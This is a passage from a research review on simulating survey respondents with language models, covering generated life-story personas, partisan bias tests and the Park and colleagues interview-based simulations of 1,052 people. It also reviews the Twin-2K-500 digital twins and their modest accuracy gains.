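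Moon and colleagues highlight improvements of up to 18% in distance and 27% in matching the correlations between questions. Those figures compare greedy matching with random matching on Llama, so they measure the benefit of choosing suitable stories over unsuitable ones. With random matching, the distance in the food survey was 0.270 on Llama and 0.274 on Mixtral, both worse than when the same demographics were written as plain sentences. An unsuitable life story can therefore give worse results than no story, even when the correct demographics accompany it.

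The stories also represented some groups better than others. In the food survey, Llama's distance was 0.200 for people aged 18 to 49 and 0.303 for those 65 and over. It was 0.233 for white respondents and 0.311 for everyone else. The label prompts produced similar gaps and did slightly worse for each of these groups. Smaller groups have fewer suitable stories, so the matches are poorer.

### Interviews with invented people

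In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) extended the method to long interviews. A single open question rarely yielded a long, coherent story, so they had base models answer a series of questions from the American Voices Project, including the earlier answers in each prompt.

Base models become incoherent in long texts. A narrator born and raised in California may later claim to have always lived in another state, or an answer may end with computer code or a credit for a sound recording. The researchers added a critic, a chat model such as GPT-4o, to check every answer. It rejects an answer only for factual contradictions or text that obviously doesn't belong, not for the narrator's opinions, and the base model then writes a new one. This check let the researchers produce about 41,000 stories without reading each one.

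The stories were tested on questions where a group's own answers are known to differ from the answers outsiders expect. Many surveys can't show whether a simulated Republican answers as Republicans do or as Democrats imagine they do, because the two sets of answers would be similar. This is the same concern as Wang and colleagues' misportrayal, but the evidence here comes from survey answers.

The first test was a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The researchers measured how much more favorably each party's supporters rated their own party than its opponents did. The table shows this gap for two of the five base models.

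| Persona | Mistral-Small: Democrats | Mistral-Small: Republicans | Llama-3.1-70B: Democrats | Llama-3.1-70B: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics as questions and answers | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Demographics as "You are ..." | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Anthology story | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Generated interview | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| People | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.61 |

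With labels, the simulated partisans hardly favored their own side. Both kinds of story increased this favoritism, but it remained weaker than in real partisans. Across the five models, generated interviews also matched the distribution of answers better than Anthology in 8 of 10 comparisons. Chen and colleagues found the opposite problem in chat models, which exaggerated the gaps between groups.

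The researchers also gave invented stories to GPT-4o using a prompting method from Park and colleagues, in which the model first writes notes on the person from the viewpoint of experts such as a psychologist. The gaps, at 1.26 and 1.49, were close to the human ones. However, Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, was 3.63 for simulated Democrats, compared with 2.21 for real ones. The simulated Democrats' ratings must therefore have varied only about half as much (1.26/3.63 = 0.35, against 1.63/2.21 = 0.74). This comparison changes both the model and the method, and it doesn't show how the method works with real interviews.

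The second test was about whether each party would break democratic rules to gain an advantage. People suspect the other party of this much more than its own members do. Generated interviews came closest to the human gap for Democrats on all five models, but Anthology came closer for Republicans on three of them.

In the third test, participants guessed how the other party's supporters rated both parties. People tend to think those ratings are more extreme than they are. With all three label prompts, simulated partisans on Llama-3.1-70B instead expected the ratings to be milder than they were. With generated interviews, they overestimated how extreme the ratings were, as people do.

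The third test examined which features of the stories mattered. It compared interviews with 1, 2, 5 and 10 questions, which averaged 598 to 2,107 words. Longer interviews matched human answers better, and a larger collection of stories also helped. The critic had the clearest effect, reducing the distance from human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Extra length is therefore of limited use if a story contradicts itself. The test used only one model and one survey. Adding questions also added topics, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

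### Sharing money with the other party

A persona that gives realistic survey answers may still behave unrealistically. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, tested generated interviews in two economic games. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. In the trust game, one player sends money, which triples before it reaches the receiver, who decides how much to return. Earlier experiments found that Democrats and Republicans give more to members of their own party.

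The researchers simulated four of these experiments with three base models and compared the stories with three kinds of label prompt. For each party, they measured how much more players gave to their own side. The stories came closest to the human figure in 21 of the 24 comparisons. In the 2019 dictator game, for example, human Republicans gave their own side 2.33 more on average. Mixtral's simulated Republicans gave 2.37 more with stories and at most 1.87 more with labels.

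The results also depended on telling the persona what year it was and repeatedly reminding it of its identity and party. In the 2014 dictator game, human players gave their own side 0.67 more on average. With Mistral-Small's stories, the difference was 0.33 without either addition, 0.14 with the year alone and 0.72 with both. The label prompts had the same two additions, so the comparison between stories and labels is fair. But the additions appear to have been tested on the same experiments that the simulation was meant to reproduce, so the close match needs confirmation on new experiments.

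### Base models and chat models

In the games study, Moon, Kang and their coauthors reply to Li and colleagues, arguing that the cheerful, left-leaning personas come from chat training, not from language models in general. Developers train chat models to be helpful and pleasant, which makes it harder for them to write as someone who is bitter, prejudiced or struggling.

They support this by measuring perplexity on human posts from Reddit. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average cross-entropy loss, so it is higher when a model predicts the text poorly. Chat models typically had 50% to 100% higher perplexity than the base models they came from.

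The Anthology experiments support the same conclusion. In the food survey, with free stories and greedy matching, the distance from the human answers was 0.227 for Llama-3-70B and 0.413 for its chat version. Label prompts also did much worse with the chat version, so chat training affects how a model answers as well as how it writes a persona.

Base models have problems too. The smaller base model Llama-3-8B was about as far from the human answers as the chat models were. Base models also represented younger people better than older ones in Anthology, and usually represented Democrats better than Republicans in the generated interviews. Repeating Li and colleagues' election experiment with base models at every level of detail would test the reply directly.

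### When more detail helps

Three studies from 2026 varied the amount or kind of detail in a persona. They measured different outcomes, and they don't support a general rule that more detailed personas are better.

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, studied how many different opinions a set of personas produces. Seven chat models answered 100 questions that real users had asked a chatbot, on topics such as religion, gender and AI ethics. The models answered as 20 imaginary people, each described at four levels of detail: an occupation alone ("You are an elementary school teacher"), basic demographics, a profile of about 60 words with income and politics, and a life story of about 150 words. A fifth condition had no persona. A model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao calculated the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

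The occupation alone provided most of the gain in variety on most models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't reliably help, and on three models it reduced variety. The 60-word profile made almost no further difference, while the short life story recovered a little variety. In a small human evaluation, annotators judged the answer based on an occupation broader 38% of the time and the one with added demographics broader 29% of the time. This difference could be due to chance.

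Adding personas increased the variety of opinions more than lengthening their descriptions did. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four random groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. Some of this difference is noise, since two random halves of the answers from a model without a persona differed by about 30%. For brainstorming, these results favor many short personas over a few long ones, but they don't show that each opinion is as common among the personas as it is among real people.

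Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, measured how much a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) differ between personas. They started with personas specified by age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a personal background. For each persona, they averaged the activations over the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. As they added attributes, the average distance between personas fell by 54% to 59% in three chat models. It fell less in base models. For example, it fell by 29% in the base version of Llama-3.2-90B, compared with 55% in the chat version.

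If a prompt contains more attributes, each one may have less influence on the average, so a smaller internal distance doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are more alike. The researchers therefore also checked whether the groups that disagreed most among humans disagreed most in simulation. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 across tasks on politics, moral dilemmas and website design. However, the researchers had selected pairs of groups with strong disagreement, and restricting the range this way tends to weaken a correlation.

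Their prediction tests are easier to interpret. The task was to predict whether a company's social media post would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and gender were right 61.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles that GPT-5.2 wrote with the help of web searches. For marketing emails, the figures were 70.0% and 58.6%. But the customer profiles describe a company's target audience, while a set of ages and genders covers a wider public. The simpler personas may have done better because they represented more of the people who saw the messages.

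Text length didn't explain these results, since expanding the same attributes into narratives of more than 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) didn't consistently improve or worsen the predictions. The choice of attributes mattered more. Education was useful for political opinions and gender for moral dilemmas, while income and political identity often made the simulations worse when combined with other attributes.

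Details related to the task may be more useful. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 30 tests from earlier studies with people and ran them on twelve models with four kinds of persona. One test checks whether simulated people share more about themselves when they control what gets published, as real participants did. Personas written for the scenario substantially improved results on tests of behavior, but had mixed effects on tests of attitudes and of the relationships between answers. Prompts that told the model to weigh privacy risks against benefits with limited attention improved results for all four kinds of persona.

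The models averaged only 50 to 64 points out of 100, and the newer and larger ones weren't reliably better. On the tests of behavior, 50 points is a poor result, because a simulation that shows no effect gets the same score. The score on these tests depends on the ratio r between the rates of a behavior under two conditions, such as disclosure with and without control, and an r of 1 gives 50 points.

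Long stories therefore help most clearly when base models answer questions about political groups using consistent stories matched to real respondents. One research group produced most of this evidence. When chat models add general biographical detail, the results range from a small gain in variety to a large political bias. No experiment has varied the kind of model, the procedure and the length of the story independently, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

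### No real person behind the story

Researchers can check whether a set of invented narrators answers like a population, but not whether one narrator answers correctly. The lonely man from Clarksville is invented, so he has no true opinion about organized religion to compare with the simulated one. Researchers also can't survey him again two weeks later, so they have no test-retest agreement to use as a benchmark.

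Anthology matches each story to a real respondent, but only on a few demographics, so comparing Hernandez's answers with those of the narrator assigned to her would not solve this problem. Details such as the narrator's strict father or lost job give the model no information about Hernandez's own life, and any similarity beyond what the demographics predict would be luck.

Better stories could lower the score. In the earlier example of women who divide 60 to 40 on the decline of religion, varied life stories could reproduce the split exactly. But the stories aren't connected to individual women, so only about 52% of the answers would match the women's own, compared with 60% if every narrator gave the majority answer. A persona needs information from the person it represents, such as a real interview, to both reflect the group's variety and predict who holds which opinion.

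## Interviews with 1,052 people: how well the simulations predicted individuals

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, November 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 real Americans. The researchers gave GPT-4o the transcript of a long interview with each person and asked it to answer the General Social Survey (GSS) as that person. The simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

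The 85% figure spread widely, sometimes without the qualification that it is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers in the retest. The policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports it correctly. The Decoder's headline, *1,000 AI agents can now predict human behavior with 85% accuracy*, presents it as plain accuracy. By the scoring the researchers now use, GPT-4o gave the same answer as the person on 65.6% of the questions. HAI's news article *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals' personalities with impressive accuracy* lists an "80% correlation" for personality and 66% for economic games. Those figures are also relative to the retest, and the correlations themselves were 0.77 and 0.51.

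In an intermediate revision of the study, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites as *LLM agents grounded in self-reports enable general-purpose simulation of individuals*, relative accuracy was 83% for simulations based on interviews, 82% for those based on survey answers and 86% for those based on both. The interview figure probably fell from 85% mainly because the researchers had stopped scoring 27 questions that were also asked in the interviews.

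For the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt every simulation with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic. The new title no longer mentions agents and refers instead to "rich self-reports", or detailed information people give about themselves. The main condition now combines the interview with survey answers, and the researchers have added models trained on participants' answers. *Conditional Endorsement* (November 2026), a simulation of how adults judge Canada's AI strategy, still cites the old figure of 85%.

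### Two hours with an AI interviewer

A survey firm recruited the participants from an online panel in the summer of 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and political party. Each person first talked for about two hours with a voice program that introduced itself as Isabella, an AI assistant. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and $30 for the second round.

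Researchers outside the team wrote the original American Voices Project script, so nobody chose its topics to suit the later tests. The shortened version has 99 questions, each with a time limit. Participants get more than ten minutes to tell their life story and 15 seconds to give their highest degree. The questions also cover family, neighborhood, work, police, politics, race, health, religion and money.

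After each answer, GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. If someone said they were born in New Hampshire and loved nature there, it might ask about a favorite trail. It asked an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview. In one excerpt, a participant describes a lonely childhood and a depressed adolescence, and recalls feeling understood by Pink Floyd's album *The Wall*. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words with a standard deviation of 2,541, so some contain far more material than others.

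In a pilot of 35 interviews, ten of them conducted by humans, transcripts from the AI interviewer were as useful for predicting GSS answers as transcripts from the human interviewers. A pilot this small could have detected only a large difference.

After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the GSS and a 44-item personality test. They then played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and comparing their two sets of responses gives the test-retest agreement.

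### Removing questions the interview had already asked

If a simulation's prompt already contains the answer to a question, a correct answer is little evidence that it can predict what a person would say. For example, the GSS asks whether the respondent's mother worked for pay for as long as a year while they were growing up, and the interview includes almost the same question. To find such overlaps, Park and colleagues paired every GSS question with every interview question, which gave 54,694 pairs. They used a language model to look for duplicates and checked the results by hand.

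The researchers removed 27 of the 177 multiple-choice questions from the scoring, including those on race, religion and party. One of the 27 asked for the participant's astrological sign, which can be worked out from the date of birth the interview asks for. Removing the 27 questions lowers the interview-based simulation's accuracy from 72.4% to 69.4%.

However, the transcript still contains the removed facts. Participants stated their race, education and party in answer to direct questions, so an interview-based simulation has most of the information in a demographic label as well as the person's life story.

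### Five personas for each participant

The researchers built five simulations of each person, which differ only in the material in the prompt:

- *Demographics*: the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age.
- *Self-written persona*: a short paragraph in which participants describe themselves as they would to a stranger. In one example, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions sports, nature, restaurants and a close family.
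- *Survey*: the person's other answers to the GSS and the personality test.
- *Interview*: the full transcript.
- *Interview and survey*: both together.

The self-written persona resembles a short generated backstory, but the person supplies the facts. In the survey conditions, the researchers removed the question the model had to answer, and for personality questions they also removed every other question about the same trait.

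Claude Opus 5.5 received one persona at a time with up to four questions and had to choose from the original answer options. In a test with 64 participants, the highest effort setting, which let it reason for longer, was as accurate as the medium one but cost almost four times as much.

### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

The table shows how often each method gave exactly the participant's answer. "Relative accuracy" is the normalized accuracy, which divides that figure by the retest's 79.5%. "Gap closed" is how far the method gets from the most-common-answer baseline (59.3%) toward the retest.

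| Method | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written persona | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Park and colleagues' own relative figures are up to one percentage point higher, because they calculate the ratio for each participant before averaging.

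The demographic simulation has a relative accuracy of 76%, only one point higher than giving everyone the most common answer. Out of 150 questions, the demographic simulation matches about 91 of a person's answers, the most common answer 89, the interview-based simulation 104, and the person's own retest 119. Knowing someone's ideology, party, race, gender and age therefore adds about two matches over using the most common answer. The interview-based simulation, with a relative accuracy of 87%, adds about 15.

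For 200 participants, the researchers also had the model state a probability for each answer option. They scored them with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual answer. A related skill score is 0 for a forecaster who always states the sample's true distribution of answers, and 1 for a perfect forecaster. The skill score was 0.03 for the demographic simulation, 0.21 for the interview simulation and 0.28 for both sources together. The demographic simulation's probabilities were well calibrated, but they hardly distinguished one person from another.

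The self-written personas did no better than demographics, although they contain true details in the person's own words. Those details evidently have to be related to the questions to make a persona predictive. Knowing that someone likes restaurants, for example, helps little in predicting what they think of the courts.

### Interviews and surveys are useful for different questions

The interview and the survey answers led to almost the same overall accuracy, but not on the same questions.

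| Type of question (number) | Demographics | Survey | Interview | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting (67) | 62% | 69% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 68% | 65% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and class (18) | 45% | 62% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
| Facts and behaviors (35) | 65% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 85% |

Surveys were better for predicting attitudes, and interviews were better for predicting facts about people's lives and how they see themselves. Combining the two improved accuracy in every section of the GSS, so each source contains information the other lacks.

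The survey's advantage on attitudes depends on having answers to closely related questions in the prompt. When the model predicts whether a person thinks sex before marriage is wrong, the prompt may contain their answer to the same question about 14- to 16-year-olds. In an earlier test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, the researchers removed the whole block of questions around the one they were predicting. The accuracy of the survey simulation fell from 64.3% to 60.2%, below the interview's 64.0%. This test may favor the interview, which can still touch on the removed topic. But the result suggests that an interview is the safer source when a researcher doesn't know what later questions will be about.

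Timing may also favor the survey-based simulation, because the survey answers in its prompt come from the same sitting as the answers it predicts, and a passing mood could affect both. When scored against the answers from two weeks later, the interview-based simulation reached 68.5% and the survey-based one 67.7%.

### Personality

The personality test gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlations in the table are between a person's five scores and the simulated ones, averaged over people. The errors are mean absolute errors, so lower is better. Errors in the economic games are on a scale from 0 to 1.

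| Method | Personality: correlation | Personality: error | Games: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average for everyone | not reported | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Self-written persona | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

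The demographic simulation's error is no lower than that of giving everyone the average scores, despite its correlation of 0.73. Correlating scores across people for one trait at a time is a harder test, on which the interview-based simulation averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

Interviews reduced the error in personality scores, though less than survey answers did. With interviews, the model identified which of a person's traits were high or low about as well as it did with survey answers, but it exaggerated the differences between the traits and misjudged their overall level more.

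The largest gain was for neuroticism, where the error fell from 0.76 with demographics to 0.62 with the interview. This fits the interview script, which asks about stress, depression and hard times. For extraversion and openness, the two-hour interview was not significantly better than the self-written paragraph.

### Economic games

Interviews didn't improve predictions of what participants did with money in the dictator game, both roles of the trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each of four players receives $4 and decides how much to put in a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperating partner earns the most.

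None of the five personas predicted these choices clearly better than the average choice would have. The small differences between the personas in the table are not statistically significant.

The transcripts do seem to contain a little information about individuals' choices. Within each game, the correlation across people between real and simulated choices averaged 0.11 for simulations based on interviews and 0.04 for those based on demographics. The games are hard to predict, since people's own choices in the two rounds correlated at only 0.44, but the simulations were still far below that.

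No interviewee says in the transcripts how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases. People who describe themselves as generous may still keep the $5 when asked to divide it with a stranger. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they respond to particular incentives, and that records of actual behavior might help.

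In the first analysis, which used GPT-4o, the interview-based simulation had a lower error in the games than the demographic one (0.284 compared with 0.304) and about the same error as the self-written persona (0.287). With Claude Opus 5.5, the demographic simulation improved, and the interview-based one no longer had an advantage over it.

### What the newer model changed

On the GSS, Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate than GPT-4o with every persona, by about four percentage points.

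| Persona | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Self-written persona | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Survey | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey | 68.3% | 72.8% |

With GPT-4o, the demographic and self-written personas scored about three points lower than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview's advantage over demographics hardly changed, from 9.4 points with the old model to 9.0 with the new one. The new model with only demographics still scores well below the old model with an interview, so a better model has not made up for missing information about the person.

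The two sets of simulations also used different prompts. For GPT-4o, the researchers added the model-written expert notes mentioned earlier and told it to reason about each option in turn. Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well without these aids.

Much of the new model's gain appears to come from steadier answers. When the researchers repeated the interview-based simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer on 96% of the questions. GPT-4o did so on 79%, about as often as people do. Randomness in the answers lowers any correlation, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

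corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of people × reliability of simulation)

On questions with ordered answers, the observed correlation between people and their interview-based simulations was 0.57 for Claude Opus 5.5. Correcting for reliability (0.76 for people and 0.99 for the model) gives 0.57 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.99) = 0.66. GPT-4o's observed correlation was lower, at 0.51, but its corrected value is 0.65. On yes-or-no questions, the corrected values are 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.71 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the older model, seems to have extracted about as much information from the transcripts but added more random variation to its answers.

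A smaller test compared OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, using the same 50 interviews and prompt. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points over that range. The best OpenAI model reached 70%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5 on these people. Both were about ten points below the people's own retest score of 80%. The much cheaper GPT-6 Luna reached 68%.

The revision also corrects several errors in the first analysis. The original demographic prompt contained about 18 background answers but no age, party or ideology, which didn't match its description. A prompt that does match scores 56.2% with GPT-4o instead of 57.9%. When calculating correlations, the code had also compared many GSS answers with the options of a different question. Fixing this lowered the correlation for GPT-4o's interview-based simulations from 0.74 to 0.61, and the retest correlation from 0.87 to 0.80. The order of the personas by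 accuracy didn't change.

### Training a model on other people's answers

All of these simulations rely on prompts alone, so the model never receives other participants' answers to the question. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, continuing its training on new examples. Each example paired one participant's interview and survey answers with the answers the model had to predict. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group.

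The fine-tuned model correctly predicted 75.2% of the GSS answers, the best result in the study and 4.3 points below the retest. Without the extra training, the same model reached 69.0% with the same material. When the researchers trained it with demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%. That version had learned what people in the sample typically answer, but it had very little information about each individual.

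In the games, the fine-tuned model had an error of 0.24, lower than that of any prompted simulation. Its error was low because it gave nearly everyone the same answer, so the result isn't evidence that it could predict how people differ.

A conventional statistical method did almost as well on the GSS. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision rules, reached 72.6% from demographics and survey answers, about as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 with both the interview and the survey. With answers to the target question from only 200 other participants, the trees reached 69.8%, slightly more than the interview-based simulation. A researcher who already has a few hundred answers to a question, plus a long survey from everyone, may not need a language model to predict the remaining answers. A prompted simulation can also predict answers to a question that nobody has answered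 yet, which the trees can't do.

The trees were no more accurate with an embedding of each interview transcript (61.6%) than with the five demographic attributes (62.1%). Claude Opus 5.5 was almost eight points more accurate than the trees with the same transcripts, so most of the transcripts' value here came from its ability to read them.

### Shorter transcripts and summaries

The researchers tested how much of the interview the model needs by deleting a random 80% of each transcript's questions and answers. Accuracy on the GSS fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the personality correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.80. The remaining 20% preserved about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics.

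An actual 24-minute interview might not do as well, because random deletion leaves a few answers on every topic, from childhood to debts. Under the script's time limits, an ordinary interview stopped after 24 minutes would have covered the participant's life story, family and friends, and only just reached their neighborhood. It would contain nothing on politics, religion or health unless the participant happened to mention them. The result suggests that a short interview should cover a broad range of topics, but this would have to be tested with real short interviews.

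In another test, GPT-4o condensed each transcript into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed most of the person's way of speaking. Accuracy was 68.7%, so the summaries kept 91% of the interview's advantage. The personality correlation was 0.82, though the way people talk might be expected to matter more for personality. The content of the interview matters much more than its style for predicting a person's survey answers, though a model may need a distinctive voice to write convincingly as that person.

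Interviews are expensive to collect, but once a transcript exists, a simulated answer costs about 0.3 cents at list prices, compared with about 12 cents for each answer participants gave in the second round. The researchers therefore recommend interviews for simulations that will serve many purposes, provided the interview covers topics related to what is being predicted. An interview about fashion, for example, wouldn't help predict someone's exercise habits.

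### How the model gets from a transcript to an answer

Even with duplicate questions removed, participants sometimes answer a survey question while talking about something else. A participant asked about their health may say they are too ill to work, which also answers a question about employment. Park and colleagues call this direct retrieval.

In other cases, the model has to combine what the person said with general knowledge, which the researchers call inference. For example, someone who has lived on disability benefits for 17 years is unlikely to have a supervisor at work, and a participant who said "I usually vote in every election" probably voted in 2016. Other inferences are much looser. The only basis for predicting one participant's opinion on the death penalty was that they called themselves very liberal.

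For 200 participants, Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether the interview transcript contained the answer to each of the 150 scored questions. On average, participants stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions in their interviews and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. These percentages depend heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviors | 32% | 70% |
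| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and voting | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

Interviews did better than surveys on facts and self-descriptions, largely because transcripts often contain or imply the answer. For personality, the transcripts covered 84% of the questions on neuroticism but only 29% of those on openness, which fits the large gain for neuroticism and the small one for openness.

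Retrieving or inferring answers from the transcript doesn't account for the interview-based simulation's whole advantage. On questions whose answers the transcript neither states nor implies, it was still about five points more accurate than the demographic simulation. In an earlier test with 59 participants, a smaller model judged which interview answers contained the answer to which survey question. After the researchers dropped the 80 survey questions that were easiest to look up, the interview-based simulation still had a relative accuracy of 79%, compared with 71% for the demographic one.

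Park and colleagues don't establish what explains the remaining cases. One possibility is that many weak hints add up, though no single passage is strong enough for a reader to cite as the basis for an answer. The labels also come from language models, and in the larger test they come from the same model that produced the simulations. If that model used a hint when answering but didn't identify it when asked to cite a passage, the case would be counted as unexplained.

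### Who took part, and who didn't

The participants were volunteers from an online panel, so quotas could make them resemble US adults only on the chosen attributes, and the match on those attributes was incomplete. Only 2.3% of participants hadn't finished high school (the target was 10.6%), 35.3% were Democrats (the target was 27.0%), and 56.4% were women. All interviews and surveys were in English, and the results may not carry over to other languages or countries.

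The main analysis included only people who returned for the second round. Of the 1,458 people whom the survey firm recorded as finishing the first round, 28% did not return. The researchers later simulated 415 people who had dropped out, using their first-round interviews, and found them about four points harder to predict. Combining the interview and survey still beat demographics by 11.8 points in this group, compared with 12.4 in the main sample. The main accuracy figures are therefore somewhat too high for the original group of recruits, but the advantage of rich material remains. Neither group includes people who were unwilling to talk to an AI about their lives for two hours.

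Before analyzing the data, the researchers filed a plan, called a preregistration, which included the comparison of interviews with demographics and self-written personas. After filing it, they added the survey conditions and the fine-tuned models and removed the 27 questions.

### Access to the interviews and the authors' companies

The code and summary results are public, and academic researchers can apply for the participants' survey answers and the simulations' answers. The interviews are not public. Life stories are hard to anonymize even after names are replaced, and participants have 25 years to ask for their data to be removed. The restriction is reasonable, but it means outside researchers can check the scoring more easily than the main experimental step, in which a model reads a transcript and answers as the person.

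Independent checks matter because several authors have a financial interest in this kind of simulation. Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein are cofounders of Simile, which develops AI simulations of human behavior, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst is a cofounder of Prior Foundry, which uses AI to simulate populations. The study's design, data collection and first analyses predate both companies, but the revisions do not. According to the authors, nobody has used the interviews commercially, and the consent terms allow only academic research.

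The revision includes several results that are inconvenient for such companies, including the failure in the economic games and the decision trees that match the best prompted simulation. Its headline figure is also more cautious, giving raw accuracy next to the retest instead of the 85%. Neither fact substitutes for a replication by another team with its own interviews.

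## Digital twins built from answers to 500 questions

A long questionnaire is another way to collect extensive material about a real person. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) presented Twin-2K-500, a data set of answers from more than 2,000 US adults to over 500 questions. Peng and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) turned these answers into digital twins and tested them in 19 new studies. Their results look much worse than those of the interview study. Twins built from the full set of answers were barely more accurate than twins built from demographics alone.

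### What goes into a twin

Participants answered the questions in four rounds that took 145 minutes on average. Of the 500 questions, 279 come from personality tests, 85 measure cognitive abilities, 48 come from experiments on biases in judgment, 40 ask whether the participant would buy a product at a given price, 34 measure economic preferences, and 14 are demographic. In one record, a Black woman from the Midwest strongly disagrees that she is talkative and says she would buy a bottle of laundry detergent for $5.98.

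A record like this for Marisol Hernandez, the invented bus driver, would include her religion and how often she attends services, but not the women who brought food when her brother was sick.

Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a prompt containing a person's full record (about 128,000 characters), the new survey, and instructions to stay consistent with the person's earlier answers and to allow for human limitations and biases. In the main experiment, every twin runs on the same unchanged model and only the prompt differs, although a Scimex news item, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the twins as trained on information about individuals.

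### Why new questions are a harder test

The data set's creators had already tested twins on questions they had held back. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) counts 88 of these questions in 17 tasks. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, about 88% of the participants' test-retest accuracy. But the tasks repeated known experiments, whose results may have been in a model's training data. The model could then reproduce a typical finding without predicting anything about the participants.

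Peng and colleagues therefore combined some replications with unpublished and newly designed studies. The studies ran between April and June 2025 with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel. Topics included sharing news, online privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and political donations. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job.

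In tasks about organ donation and sharing headlines, the twins matched published findings better than they matched the people they represented, which shows why familiar experiments can mislead. In the well-known organ donation task, the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, but the participants showed none. In a less familiar task about green energy plans, the participants showed the effect and the twins didn't. A reminder to consider accuracy made the twins more discerning about which headlines they would share, as earlier research would predict, but had no reliable effect on the participants.

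Average accuracy was nonetheless higher on the new studies (0.748) than on the original held-back questions (0.717). The score also depends on the answer scales and on how much people disagree, so the higher average doesn't mean the new answers were easier to predict. Each score has to be compared with baselines on the same questions.

### Small gains from the full record

The table compares twins that received different amounts of information. Accuracy is the distance-based score explained earlier. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged over the outcomes.

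| Prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0 expected |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the twins' accuracy comes from the model's general knowledge. Their accuracy is 0.014 higher than that of predictions made without personal information, which brings the average prediction only 0.08 points closer to the person's answer on a seven-point scale. Compared with predictions based on demographics, the gain is 0.002, or 0.01 points on the same scale.

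The correlations improved more clearly. For the earlier question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. That correlation was unusually high. A typical one was about 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

The extra information didn't improve estimates of the average answer either. The twins' average differed from the participants' by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. A researcher could estimate the average about as precisely by asking eight to ten real people.

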